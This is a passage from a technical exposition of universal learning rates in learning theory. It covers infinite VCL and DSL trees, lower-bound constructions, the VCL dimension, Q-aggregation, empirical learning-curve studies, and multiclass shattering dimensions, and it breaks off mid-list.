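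Bousquet and colleagues point out that the argument works for any class H, not just the class of all classifiers, if there is an infinite sequence of points x₁, x₂, … such that H shatters the first n of them for every n. They call the set of these points finitely shattered. One such class consists of the functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at only finitely many points and 0 elsewhere.

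### Slow rates from an infinite VCL tree

The paper's own theorem uses an infinite VCL tree in place of the finitely shattered set. If a class has such a tree, then for every learner and every rate function R, some realizable distribution gives an expected error of at least R(n)/40 at infinitely many n.

In the proof for linear rates, each node on the random branch has one point. The node adds at most about 1/n to the error after n examples, because a point with much higher probability is almost certainly in the sample. A node with k points can add about k/n. If k is at least n·R(n), the node can have total probability R(n) with no point above probability 1/n.

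Let level k be the level of the tree whose nodes have k points. The proof selects sample sizes n₁ < n₂ < … and a level kᵢ for each, and it puts all the probability on those levels. For each i:

- the node at level kᵢ has probability C·R(nᵢ), divided equally among its points, where C is a constant between ½ and 1;
- each of these points has probability at most 1/nᵢ;
- all deeper nodes together have probability at most 1/nᵢ.

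Fair coin tosses label every point of each node on the way down, and these labels determine the branch. The distribution is realizable for every outcome of the tosses, for the same reason as in the linear case.

The learner now receives nᵢ examples. With probability C·R(nᵢ), the test point is in the node at level kᵢ. Each example then equals the test point or lies deeper with probability at most 2/nᵢ, so the probability that none of them does is at least (1 − 2/nᵢ)^(nᵢ), which exceeds 1/9 once nᵢ is at least 12. When none does, the data give no information about the coin toss for the test point, because other points in the same node get their labels from separate tosses. The learner is therefore wrong with probability ½, and its error, averaged over branches, is at least C·R(nᵢ)/18, which is at least R(nᵢ)/36. As for linear rates, Fatou's lemma then yields one branch on which the error is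 at least R(nᵢ)/40 for infinitely many i, where lowering the constant from 1/36 to 1/40 leaves room for this step.

Hanneke and Moran note that the lower bound also holds for noisy data, since it holds without noise. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* applies the proof to learners that minimize squared error, using an explicit infinite VCL tree for a class that is only countably infinite.

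### The sample sizes for a logarithmic rate

The proof defines the sample sizes nᵢ and levels kᵢ recursively. Assuming R(1) = 1, it starts with n₁ = k₁ = 1. Each later nᵢ is the smallest n > nᵢ₋₁ such that R(n) ≤ R(nⱼ)/(2^(i−j)·kⱼ) for every j < i. The level kᵢ is the larger of ⌈nᵢ·R(nᵢ)⌉ and kᵢ₋₁ + 1.

For R(n) = 1/log₂(2n), the second sample size must satisfy R(n) ≤ ½, so n₂ = 2 and k₂ = 2. The third must satisfy R(n) ≤ ½/(2·2) = 1/8, so n₃ = 128 and k₃ = 128/8 = 16. The fourth must satisfy R(n) ≤ (1/8)/(2·16) = 1/256, which first holds at n₄ = 2²⁵⁵, or about 6 × 10⁷⁶.

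| Sample size nᵢ | R(nᵢ) | Points in the node | Probability of the node | Average error of the best learner | R(nᵢ)/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 128 | 1/8 | 16 | 0.077 | 0.016 | 0.0031 |
| 2²⁵⁵ | 1/256 | 2²⁴⁷ | 0.0024 | 0.00048 | 0.000098 |

The fifth sample size is 2^(2²⁵⁶ − 1). The column for the best learner shows averages over branches and assumes that no point occurs twice in the tree. That learner remembers every label in the sample and uses the deepest point it has seen to determine all the labels higher up.

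The sizes nᵢ are far apart because everything below level kᵢ has probability at most 1/nᵢ. The next node therefore cannot have probability C·R(nᵢ₊₁) until R has fallen to about 1/nᵢ, which takes longer the more slowly R falls. For R(n) = 1/√n, the first five sizes are 1, 4, 64, 16,384 and about a billion.

Between these sizes the error can be far below R(n). In the logarithmic example, the best learner's average error is 0.0012 at a thousand examples, about half of R(n)/40. It stays near 0.0012 until about 10⁷⁵ examples, because until then the learner has learned the first three nodes but seen almost nothing of the fourth. At 2²⁶³ examples the error has dropped to about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁸, while R(n) is still 0.0038. A learning curve can therefore satisfy the theorem with high error only at sample sizes that are extremely far apart, and very low error at most others.

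### A class with a tree and no finitely shattered set

Any infinite set whose finite subsets are all shattered gives an infinite VCL tree. The root contains the set's first point, every node on the second level contains the next two, every node on the third level contains the next three, and so on. Bousquet and colleagues show that some classes have an infinite VCL tree but no such set, so the older condition, that such a set exists, is sufficient for arbitrarily slow rates but not necessary.

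The domain in their example is the set of points in an infinite tree of the VCL shape whose points are all different. Each infinite path through the tree defines one classifier, which gives the points on the path the labels that the path follows and gives every other point the label 0. The class H of these classifiers has an infinite VCL tree by construction.

But H cannot shatter two points from different nodes. If neither node lies above the other, no path visits both, so no classifier labels both points 1. If one lies above the other, every classifier that labels the lower point 1 has a path through the lower node, so all such classifiers give the upper point the same label. Every shattered set therefore lies inside a single node. Nodes are finite, so no infinite set is finitely shattered.

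For this class, unlike the class of all classifiers, the error cannot stay above a slow rate at every n. Every realizable distribution here has a path whose classifier is correct with probability one, and all points labelled 1 lie on that path. Consider the learner that finds the deepest point labelled 1 in the sample, labels everything above it accordingly, remembers the labels it has seen, and predicts 0 elsewhere. For a given level, let Q be the probability of drawing a point labelled 1 below that level. If the sample contains such a point, the learner's error is at most Q. With n ≈ (1/Q)·ln(1/Q) examples, the sample lacks such a point with probability at most Q, so the expected error is at most 2Q, which is at most about 2 ln(n)/n.

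Deeper levels have smaller Q and give larger n, so this happens at infinitely many sample sizes. If Q instead reaches zero at some level, only finitely many points have label 1, and the error falls exponentially. A single learner therefore comes within a logarithmic factor of a linear rate infinitely often on every realizable distribution, even though the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

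## Universal rates compared with PAC guarantees and measured curves

The optimal universal rate of a class depends on which infinite trees it has, while its uniform rate depends on its VC dimension. If the VC dimension V is finite, the bound V/n holds on every realizable distribution, so the universal rate of a PAC learnable class may be exponential or linear but is never arbitrarily slow. A class with infinite VC dimension has no uniform rate, but its universal rate may be any of the three.

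| VC dimension | Exponential | Linear | Arbitrarily slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite | thresholds on the positive integers | thresholds on the real line | impossible |
| Infinite | subsets of a single finite block | the same, plus thresholds on the real line | all functions on the positive integers |

### An exponential rate without PAC learnability

Bousquet and colleagues use the block class from the section on linear rates, without the thresholds, to show that an exponential rate does not imply PAC learnability. Each function in the class equals 1 on some subset of one finite block and 0 everywhere else. The blocks make the VC dimension infinite, so there is no uniform rate.

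The class still has no infinite Littlestone tree. The root of any tree lies in some block of size k. If the root's label is 1, only the 2^(k−1) subsets of that block that contain the root remain, so the tree has at most k − 1 further levels on that side.

A very simple learner achieves the exponential rate. It predicts 1 exactly at the points it has seen with label 1. Under a realizable distribution, all positive points of positive probability lie in the same block, because any function in the class errs on at least one of two positive points from different blocks. The learner errs only on positive points missing from the sample. If these points have probabilities p₁, …, pₘ, its expected error is

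Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the smallest of them.

If the distribution is uniform on a block of k points and all labels are 1, the learning curve is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. The learner needs 44 examples to reach an error of 1% when k = 10, 4,603 when k = 1,000, and 4.6 million when k is a million. Each curve is exponential, but no single sample size is enough to reach 1% error for every k.

Adding the thresholds back changes the optimal rate to 1/n, and there is still no uniform rate.

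### Circles and lattices

Bousquet and colleagues concede that such examples may look artificial, and add two geometric classes with exponential rates. In one, each classifier tests whether an object lies on a particular curve, surface or higher-dimensional manifold. The class uses a fixed vector g(x) = (g₁(x), …, g_d(x)) of numerical features of an object x. Each classifier has a matrix A with d columns and outputs 1 when A·g(x) = 0. For example, if the objects are points in the plane, the features are 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁² + x₂², and A has one row, the sets labelled 1 include every circle and every line.

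Any Littlestone tree for this class has a path on which every label is 1. For each point on that path, some classifier labels the point 0 and all earlier points 1. The point's feature vector is therefore not a linear combination of the earlier vectors. At most d vectors in d dimensions can be linearly independent, so the tree has at most d levels.

The matching learner predicts 1 when the feature vector of x is a linear combination of the vectors of the positive examples. For a circle, three positive examples are enough, since three points determine a circle. If the circle has probability 0.1, spread continuously along it, the learner's expected error is 0.1 times the probability that the sample contains fewer than three points from the circle. This is 0.00019 after 100 examples and 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ after 200. The VC dimension of the class is at most 4, so the PAC bound guarantees only 0.04 after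 100 examples and 0.02 after 200.

If the label is instead 1 everywhere inside the circle, the rate is linear, because discs act as intervals along any straight line and one can bisect the position of an endpoint forever. The fast rate for circles also needs exact data, since any measurement error in the coordinates moves the positive points off the circle and makes the distribution unrealizable.

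The other geometric class, half-spaces with positive weights on lists of natural numbers, has an exponential rate, and its learner was described in the discussion of exponential rates. Half-spaces on real vectors have a linear rate. The difference depends on the sign of the weights as well as on the data being whole numbers. If weights may be negative, a half-space can label the pair (q, p) by whether p/q is at least some number θ. Fractions p/q come arbitrarily close to every positive number, so one can bisect the possible values of θ as on the real line, and the rate is again linear.

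### Nonuniform learning

In 1994, Benedek and Itai proposed a nonuniform model that lies between PAC learning and universal learning. The error bound in this model may depend on the correct classifier h but not on the distribution of the objects. A class H is learnable if there is a single learner such that, for every h in H, the learner's largest expected error over all distributions that h labels perfectly goes to zero as n grows.

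They proved that H is learnable in this sense exactly when it is a countable union of classes H₁, H₂, … of finite VC dimension. To learn such a union, the learner goes through the list and outputs a classifier from the first class that contains a perfect fit to the sample. If h belongs to the tenth class, the learner never goes beyond the tenth, and the union of the first ten classes has finite VC dimension. The PAC bound for that union depends on h only through its position in the list.

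Nonuniform learnability does not imply a universal rate. The class H of functions on the positive integers that equal 1 at finitely many points is countable, so it is a countable union of one-function classes and is nonuniformly learnable. Yet H requires arbitrarily slow rates, because universal learning does not require H to contain a perfect classifier. Benedek and Itai do require one, and in their setting every countable class would have an exponential rate. A learner could output the first function in a fixed list of the class that fits the sample, and it could err only by choosing one of the finitely many functions listed before the correct one.

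An exponential universal rate does not imply nonuniform learnability either. A counterexample is the class from the online game, where the objects are finite sets of real numbers and the classifier h_y outputs 1 when the set contains y. This class is online learnable, so its rate is exponential, but it is not nonuniformly learnable.

Now suppose this class were a countable union of classes of finite VC dimension. Since there are uncountably many real numbers y, one class in the union would contain h_y for infinitely many y. That class would have infinite VC dimension, which is a contradiction. To shatter two objects, for example, choose four of these numbers and call them y₀₀, y₀₁, y₁₀ and y₁₁. Let S₁ = {y₁₀, y₁₁} and S₂ = {y₀₁, y₁₁}. Each of the four classifiers gives S₁ and S₂ the labels in its subscript. The same construction with 2^m numbers shatters m objects, for any m.

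### The part of the constant that the class determines

The main objection to universal rates is that a bound with unknown constants gives no information at any particular sample size. After a million examples, the learner for the block class has an error of about e^(−1000) on a uniform distribution over a block of a thousand points and 0.37 on one over a block of a million points, yet both curves count as exponential under the theorem. No finite stretch of a learning curve could refute the theorem, because the constant C can be arbitrarily large. *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, a later paper by Bousquet and colleagues, states that neither its own results nor those of the original theory describe learning curves at any finite sample size. But it shows that the class alone determines part of the constant.

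The problem goes back to Antos and Lugosi, who asked for the largest number d′ such that, for every learner, some fixed realizable distribution has expected error at least d′/n for infinitely many n. They showed that the error on one fixed distribution exceeds a constant times k/n infinitely often for several classes with k parameters, including half-spaces, balls, polyhedra with a given number of faces, and a class of neural networks. They also showed that for every d there is a class of VC dimension d for which d′ is nearly d/2.

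They had no general rule, and concluded that neither the VC dimension nor the growth in the number of labellings determines the answer. For example, thresholds produce n + 1 labellings on n points whether the domain is the integers or the real line, yet the two classes have different rates. The general lower bound from the trichotomy did not help either, because it is the same, 1/(32n), for every class with a linear rate.

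The VCL dimension of H, a new dimension, is the largest d for which H has an infinite d-VCL tree. A d-VCL tree is like a VCL tree, except that every node holds exactly d points and has 2^d branches. For d = 1 it is a Littlestone tree. The VCL dimension is 0 if H has no infinite Littlestone tree, and it never exceeds the VC dimension.

| Class | VC dimension | VCL dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on the positive integers | 1 | 0 |
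| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | 1 |
| Intervals on the real line | 2 | 2 |
| Half-spaces in m dimensions | m + 1 | m |
| Subsets of a single block, plus real thresholds | infinite | 1 |

The one-dimensional case shows why half-spaces lose one dimension. Here half-spaces are half-lines pointing left or right, and they shatter any two points. Once the left point has label 0 and the right point has label 1, only half-lines pointing right remain, and these are thresholds, which shatter no pair.

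Bousquet and colleagues prove that if the VCL dimension d is finite, some learner satisfies

E[er(ĥₙ)] ≤ 8d/n + C·e^(−cn)

for every realizable distribution and every n. Only C and c depend on the distribution. Conversely, for every learner some realizable distribution has expected error at least d/(100n) at infinitely many n. Antos and Lugosi's d′ therefore lies between d/100 and 8d.

The linear part is the same for all distributions because the learner can work with tuples of fixed length. In the general algorithm for linear rates, the learner excludes a labelling for each tuple of k points, where k depends on the data, and the constant grows with k. If H has no infinite (d + 1)-VCL tree, the learner can eventually exclude a labelling for every d + 1 points, whatever the distribution. The one-inclusion predictor then has an error of order d/n. The time needed to find the excluded labellings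 still depends on the distribution, and the exponential term accounts for it.

When d is positive, the exponential term in the theorem's bound can be replaced by one that falls doubly exponentially, though with different constants, because a large enough C makes the bound trivial until the linear term dominates. The formula therefore doesn't imply that a measured curve is the sum of a linear and an exponential curve.

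For half-spaces in 1,000 dimensions, the new lower bound is 10/n, which is 320 times the old one. The upper bound is often weaker than the PAC bound. For intervals with 100 examples, its linear part alone is 0.16, while V/n, where V is the VC dimension, is 0.02. Separating the linear part from the rest of the upper bound is most useful when the VCL dimension is much smaller than the VC dimension. For the block class with real thresholds, PAC theory gives no rate, but the linear part is 8/n.

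The paper also states the result in PAC terms. For any error ε and failure probability δ, the learner's error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples n is at least a constant times d·log(1/δ)/ε and also at least k(P), the "kick-in time" of the distribution. No bound on k(P) holds for all distributions. On a uniform block of 1,000 positive points, for example, the simple learner's error falls below 1/n and stays there after about 9,100 examples. With a million points, this takes about 16.6 million examples. A user who does not know the distribution cannot tell whether the kick-in time has passed, so this result only partly answers the objection.

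If the VCL dimension is infinite but no infinite VCL tree exists, the rate is linear, but its constant can be arbitrarily large depending on the distribution. For every learner and every number K, there is a distribution on which the learner's error is at least K/n for infinitely many n. One such class has a separate copy of m-dimensional space for each m, and each member is a half-space in one copy and equals 0 on all the others. Bousquet and colleagues leave open how to determine C and c, and how to narrow the factor of 800 between their upper and lower bounds.

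### One learner with both guarantees

Another way to deal with the unknown constants would be to use a single learner that has both a uniform bound at every n and an exponential learning curve on every fixed distribution. The smallest-positive learner for thresholds on the positive integers has both. The September 2026 paper *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* asks whether such a learner exists in general.

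The paper studies regression instead of classification. Labels are numbers between 0 and 1 and may be noisy. The squared loss of a predictor f on an example (x, y) is (f(x) − y)², and the excess risk of f is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in the class.

For a finite class of M functions, the best uniform bound on the excess risk is of order log(M/δ)/n with probability at least 1 − δ. On each fixed distribution, ERM's excess risk is positive with probability at most M·e^(−Δ²n/8), where Δ is the smallest positive excess risk in the class. But its worst-case expected excess risk is of order √(log M/n). This is because ERM has to pick one function, and for each n some distribution makes two functions too similar for n examples to tell apart reliably.

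Learners that mix several functions can do better in the worst case. Under squared loss, the loss of an average is lower than the average of the losses by the variance of the predictions. But many mixtures always keep some weight on bad functions. For example, the progressive mixture estimator averages the predictors formed after 0, 1, 2, …, n examples, so the first predictor, which is chosen without data, has weight 1/(n + 1). For some class of two functions and some distribution, the expected excess risk is therefore at least 1/(8(n + 1)²) for every n, which rules out an exponential rate.

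Q-aggregation avoids both problems. It chooses the weights of a mixture to minimize half the mixture's loss on the sample plus half the weighted average of the individual functions' losses. Earlier work had shown that it achieves the optimal uniform bound. The new paper proves that on every fixed distribution, the excess risk of Q-aggregation is zero or less, except with exponentially small probability. The excess risk can be negative because a mixture may beat every function in the class. So for finite classes, one learner can have both guarantees.

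For infinite classes this can be impossible, even when separate learners achieve each guarantee. In the paper's example, the function fᵢ equals 1 at the integer i and ½ everywhere else. Suppose the probability of x = i decreases exponentially in i and every label is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. Predicting ½ everywhere is then optimal. Take a point i of probability about 1/φ. With probability about e^(−cn/φ), for some constant c, a sample of size n has about n/φ examples at i, all labeled 1, and none beyond i. To fail much less often than that, the learner must still predict about ½ at i on such samples.

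If the label at i is instead always 1 and no larger integer occurs, misleading samples become typical, and the learner still predicts ½ at i. Since fᵢ is now the best function, the learner's excess risk is about ¼ · 1/φ. A uniform bound of order 1/φ(n) therefore comes with a failure probability of at least about e^(−cn/φ(n)) on some fixed distribution, for infinitely many n. For φ(n) = √n, the uniform bound is of order 1/√n and the failure probability is of order e^(−c√n). If the uniform bound is of order 1/n, the failure probability need not shrink.

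The paper also gives a learner that achieves each of these compromises up to constants. It trains the best uniform learner and the best exponential learner on half the data, then combines them by Q-aggregation on the other half, with a prior weight that favours one or the other. The argument relies on squared loss, and the paper leaves the corresponding question for classification open.

### Measured learning curves

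A measured learning curve comes from one data source, as universal learning assumes. But the curve may not follow the optimal universal rate. Even when that rate is linear, the error may fall much faster on some distributions.

Thresholds on the real line have a linear rate, but suppose that no object lies within γ of the true threshold t, and that the intervals from t − 3γ to t − γ and from t + γ to t + 3γ each have probability p. A learner places its threshold halfway between the largest object labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Once the sample contains an object from each interval, this midpoint is within γ of t, and the learner's error is zero. With n examples, the probability that its error is positive is therefore at most 2(1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 0.00007 for p = 0.05 and n = 200.

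A gap of this kind is called a margin. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) states that exponential curves in machine learning require strong assumptions, such as a margin or a learner that chooses its own training examples. This is true for classes like thresholds on the real line. A class without an infinite Littlestone tree can be learned at an exponential rate without a margin, but the labels must be free of noise, and restricting the problem to such a class is itself a strong assumption.

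The same paper shows that one learner can have differently shaped learning curves on different distributions. In its model, the curve after D examples is e^(−D/K) when K items are equally frequent, and a power law when the k-th item has frequency proportional to k^(−(1+β)), as in Zipf's law for words. The learner for the block class shows the same effect. The table gives its error when all labels are 1, for 100 equally frequent objects and for infinitely many objects where the i-th has frequency proportional to 1/i².

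| Examples | 100 equally frequent objects | Frequencies proportional to 1/i² |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.0069 |

The last column is close to 0.69/√n. A noise-free curve this slow is possible because any class that fits every labelling of infinitely many objects has an infinite VCL tree. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) uses a toy model to find out whether power laws are universal or depend on the data distribution. The model's error falls as n^(−β) for any chosen β > 0.

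Power laws are also what researchers usually fit to neural networks. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) reports that the formula

e(n) = α + η·n^γ

with negative γ fits the error of deep networks very well and also predicts the error at sample sizes left out of the fit. Most of the curves are locally close to a straight line when plotted against 1/√n.

The noise-free trichotomy does not apply here, because labels in real data are usually noisy and α is usually positive. Hanneke and Moran prove that without realizability the optimal rate of the excess error is e⁻ⁿ, slightly slower than exponential, faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. In the first three cases, a learner whose excess error stayed proportional to 1/√n forever would not be optimal for its class.

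No measurement can establish what happens forever, and the fitted exponents are too imprecise to reveal much about it. The 2020 paper warns that small changes in the data shift α, η and γ together, so their values cannot be compared between curves. For example, the curves 0.1 + 2/√n and 0.1333 + 26.67/n never differ by more than 0.0042 between 400 and 1,600 examples, though one falls as 1/√n and the other as 1/n. At 25,600 examples they predict errors of 0.1125 and 0.1344.

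A neural network of fixed size on a digital computer can compute only finitely many functions, so the theory, taken literally, implies an exponential learning curve for it. A network with a million 32-bit weights can compute at most 2^32,000,000 functions. With that number as |H|, the bound |H|e^(−εn) would not fall below 1 until about 2.2 billion examples, even without noise and with a smallest positive error ε as large as 0.01. The exponential decay may begin earlier than the bound shows, but the theorem does not give the sample size at which it begins.

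Viering and Loog found reports of both power-law and exponential curves in the literature, and concluded that no single model fits all learning curves. Some curves do not fall steadily. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) trained 28 standard classifiers on 265 datasets, mostly tabular, for *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves. The training sizes start at 16 and grow by about 9% at each step, and each curve averages 25 runs on different splits of the data.

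They then tested whether each curve was monotone (never rising) and convex (with diminishing returns), counting only violations that were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the 72 most carefully chosen datasets, 14.3% of the curves failed at least one test, compared with at most 5% expected by chance. Rescaling every feature to the same mean and spread reduced the share to 11.2%.

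The share of misbehaving curves varied widely by classifier. It was 1.5% for decision trees, 3.0% for random forests, 5.3% for logistic regression, 27.9% for small neural networks, 37.7% for linear discriminant analysis and 58.1% for support vector machines with a sigmoid kernel. Linear discriminant analysis draws a flat boundary between classes, and its error often peaks when the number of examples is about equal to the number of features.

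These bumps are consistent with the theory because a universal rate is an upper bound on the curve, and the curve may rise and fall beneath it. For example, a learner that guesses differently at even and odd sample sizes can have an exponential rate even if its curve jumps up at every second step. Some of the neural networks improved suddenly after a long plateau, and the distributions used to prove arbitrarily slow rates also produce plateaus and sharp drops.

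Bumps matter when extrapolating a learning curve. Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law, and the typical squared error of the fit was more than ten times larger on non-monotone curves.

On 7.1% of the curves, the error ended significantly higher than at some smaller sample size. The error of a universally consistent learner converges to the Bayes error, the lowest possible, so it cannot stay above an earlier value for good. Several of the classifiers in the database, such as the linear ones, are not universally consistent. But Yan and colleagues caution that some of the curves that ended higher might fall again with more data.

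## More than two labels

The theory so far covers yes-or-no questions. A program that predicts the next word of a text has one label for each word in its vocabulary, and one that predicts a count has infinitely many labels. The definitions of error, realizable distributions and universal rates stay the same when the set of labels Y is larger than {0, 1}.

The proof that no learner beats the exponential rate also works with more than two labels. It requires two members of H that agree at one point and disagree at another. With K labels, any class of more than K members contains such a pair, because functions that disagree everywhere must all have different labels at any one point. With infinitely many labels, even an infinite class may contain no such pair. The constant functions with values 1, 2, 3, … are one such class, and a single example identifies the right function. From here on, H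 contains such a pair and satisfies the usual measurability condition.

A binary class shatters d points if it produces all 2^d labellings of them. With ten labels, requiring all 10^d labellings would be too strict. A class that uses only the labels 3 and 7, in every combination, is exactly as hard to learn as the class of all binary functions, yet it produces only 2^d of the 10^d labellings. There are several reasonable ways to relax the requirement, and they lead to different dimensions.

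### Three kinds of shattering

Each definition below gives a condition for H to shatter the points x₁, …, x_d. The corresponding dimension is the size of the largest set H shatters in that sense.

- Natarajan: there are two labels for each point such that H produces all 2^d labellings that choose one of the two at every point.
- Graph: there is one reference labelling such that, for every subset of the points, some member of H agrees with the reference on the subset and disagrees with it at every other point.
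- Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz (DS): the labellings that H produces include a pseudo-cube. This is a finite, non-empty set of label vectors in which every vector has, for each point, a neighbour that differs from it at that point only.

Three small classes on two points x and x′ show the differences. In the table, 34 means label 3 at x and label 4 at x′.

| Class | Labellings | Natarajan | DS | Graph |
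|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hexagon | 12, 32, 34, 54, 56, 16 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Forest | 00, 01, 10, 22 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

*An Optimal Sauer Lemma Over k-ary Alphabets* (2026) gives the hexagon as an example and explains how to draw such classes. Each label of x and each label of x′ gets its own dot, and each labelling is a line joining its two labels. The square is a loop of four lines, the hexagon is a loop of six, and the forest has no loop.

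A class Natarajan-shatters the pair exactly when its drawing contains a loop of four lines. A loop of any length is enough for DS-shattering, because every label on a loop belongs to two lines. The class drawn as a forest graph-shatters the pair with 00 as the reference labelling, because 01 agrees with 00 only at x, 10 only at x′, and 22 at neither point.

The Natarajan dimension is never larger than the DS dimension, because the labellings in its definition form a pseudo-cube. The DS dimension is never larger than the graph dimension, because any vector in a pseudo-cube can serve as the reference. For every subset of the points, moving from the reference to a neighbour at each point of the subset in turn gives a vector that differs from the reference exactly on that subset. With two labels, a vector has only one possible neighbour at each point, so a pseudo-cube on d points must contain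 all 2^d vectors, and all three dimensions equal the VC dimension.

With K labels, the graph dimension is at most 5 log₂ K times the Natarajan dimension, a known bound that *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* uses. For ten labels the factor is about 17. So when the number of labels is finite, the three dimensions are either all finite or all infinite, and a class is PAC learnable exactly when they are finite.

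### What a pseudo-cube does to a learner

The Natarajan dimension was long a candidate for the dimension that determines PAC learnability. In 2022, Brukhim and colleagues proved that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite, and found a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension. Their example needs infinitely many labels because, by the bound above, a pseudo-cube on d points with Natarajan dimension 1 has at least 2^(d/5) labels, which is over a million for d = 100.

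Pseudo-cubes make learning hard because they can take the place of fair coin tosses. For any point and any label y, at most half of the vectors in a pseudo-cube have label y at that point, because each of these has a neighbour with another label there, and no two share that neighbour. If we fix the labels of some points, the vectors with those labels also form a pseudo-cube on the remaining points.

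Suppose the true labels are a vector drawn uniformly at random from the pseudo-cube. Whatever labels a learner has seen at the other points, its prediction at an unseen point is wrong with probability at least ½. On the hexagon, a learner without any data is wrong about x with probability at least 2/3. If it has seen label 3 at x, the label of x′ is equally likely to be 2 or 4.

The graph dimension fails in the opposite way, because it can be infinite for a class that is very easy to learn. Let the objects be the positive integers. For every finite set A of positive integers, let f_A label each member of A with the set A itself and every other integer with the symbol *. With * everywhere as the reference, these functions graph-shatter any finite set of points. But a single example with a label other than * identifies the function. A learner that predicts * until it sees such an example has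 expected error p(1 − p)ⁿ after n examples, where p is the probability of A, and this is below 1/n for every p. The DS dimension of the class is 1.

### Exponential rates

In a multiclass Littlestone tree, each node has a point and two branches with different labels, and the pair of labels may change from node to node. As before, each finite path must agree with some member of H. The rate is exponential exactly when H has no infinite tree of this kind.

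With more than two labels, player P_A in the game behind the online learner names a point and two labels, and P_L picks one of the two. The binary proof then needs a change, because on real data the learner sees only the point and does not know which two labels to give to the winning strategy. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* solves this with the ordinal dimension. At any point x, at most one label can be fixed without lowering the dimension of H. If there were two, one could join their trees under x to get trees for H that can grow for longer than its dimension allows. The learner predicts the label that keeps the dimension the same, or any label if all of them lower it. Every mistake then lowers an ordinal, and the rest of the proof is the same as for two labels.

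For the functions f_A, the exceptional label is always *, because any other label leaves only one function. The general method therefore gives the simple learner described above.

The paper's example extends the half-spaces with positive weights on lists of natural numbers to K labels. Each label k = 1, …, K has a score w_k·x − b_k, and x gets the label with the highest score. The weights never decrease from one label to the next, so increasing the coordinates of x never lowers its label. One learner predicts the largest k for which x is at least as large, in every coordinate, as some weighted average of the examples with label k. If there is no such k, it predicts 1. It makes finitely many mistakes for each label, by the same argument as for two labels.

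On real coordinates, the same class contains the thresholds on the real line, so it has an infinite Littlestone tree. Any class with such a tree has a rate no faster than 1/n, by the same random-branch argument as for two labels. Extra labels do not help the learner, because a prediction that matches neither branch of a node is always wrong.

### Finitely many labels

Kalavasis, Velegkas and Karbasi (2022), in *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework*, proved the trichotomy for any finite number of labels. They use Natarajan-Littlestone (NL) trees in place of VCL trees. A node at level t, counting the root as level 1, holds t points and two different labels for each point. It has 2^t branches, one for each way of choosing one of the two labels for every point. A class with an infinite Littlestone tree has optimal rate 1/n if it has no infinite NL tree, and requires arbitrarily slow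 rates if it has one.

The linear-rate learner works as in the binary case, except that in the game P_A now names two labels for each of its t points, and P_L chooses one label from each pair. Real examples have only one label each, so the learner checks whether a second label can be added at each of the last t points so that P_L's winning strategy would choose exactly the true labels. If so, it records the round. Once t stops growing, the learner can exclude one of the 2^t label combinations for any t points and any two labels for each.

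The labellings of a finite set of points that remain after these exclusions have Natarajan dimension at most t − 1. The learner then needs a predictor for a list of labellings of small Natarajan dimension, and the number of labels matters at this step.

With two labels, an edge of the one-inclusion graph joins two labellings that differ at only one point. With K labels, an edge contains all the labellings that agree everywhere except at one given point, so it can contain up to K of them. The predictor selects one labelling from each edge in advance, so on an edge with m labellings it makes a mistake for m − 1 of them. Kalavasis and colleagues cite a bound of order N·log(K)/n on the expected error, where N is the Natarajan dimension.

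For a fixed number of labels K, ln K is a constant and the rate is 1/n. The logarithm grows slowly, from 2.3 for ten labels to 10.8 for 50,000. But for infinitely many labels the bound is infinite. A better analysis of the same learner could not help, because some classes of Natarajan dimension 1 are not learnable at any uniform rate.

### Trees of pseudo-cubes

*Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning*, by Hanneke, Moran and Zhang, covers every countable set of labels by building trees from pseudo-cubes. In a Daniely-Shalev-Shwartz-Littlestone (DSL) tree, a node at level t holds t points and a pseudo-cube of labellings for them, with one branch for each vector in the pseudo-cube. For every finite path, some member of H must agree with the labels along it. Unlike in a VCL or NL tree, nodes at the same level can have different numbers of branches, because pseudo-cubes on the same number of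 points come in many sizes. For example, a hexagon has six vectors, and loops of eight or ten lines are also pseudo-cubes.

The paper proved the following for countable label sets:

| Infinite trees | Universal rate |
|---|---|
| No Littlestone tree | e⁻ⁿ |
| A Littlestone tree but no DSL tree | at most (log² n)/n, and no faster than 1/n |
| A DSL tree | arbitrarily slow |

The proof for the last row follows the binary one, with a random path that takes each branch of a node with equal probability. The labels of different points in a node are no longer independent, as they were in the binary proof, where each was set by a separate coin toss. But by the two properties of pseudo-cubes described above, a learner that has seen all the other points of the node is still wrong at the last one with probability at least ½, which is enough for the binary calculation to carry over.

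### Where Natarajan-Littlestone and graph-Littlestone trees fail

The paper also gives a class that has an infinite DSL tree but not even an NL tree of depth 2. The class is built from the pseudo-cubes of Brukhim and colleagues, which exist on any number of points and have finitely many labels and Natarajan dimension 1.

A class of functions can be defined from an infinite tree. Each node at level t has t new points, a t-dimensional pseudo-cube with new labels, and one branch for each vector of the pseudo-cube. Each branch defines a function in the class, which follows the labels on the path from the root through that branch and equals * at all other points. Each level has finitely many nodes, so there are countably many points and labels. The tree is an infinite DSL tree for this class, so the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

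An NL tree of depth 2 would need a pair of points that the class Natarajan-shatters, which means a loop of four lines in the drawing of the pair. No pair has one:

- If both points belong to the same node, the labellings are those of the pseudo-cube, which contain no such loop, plus a separate line for (*, *).
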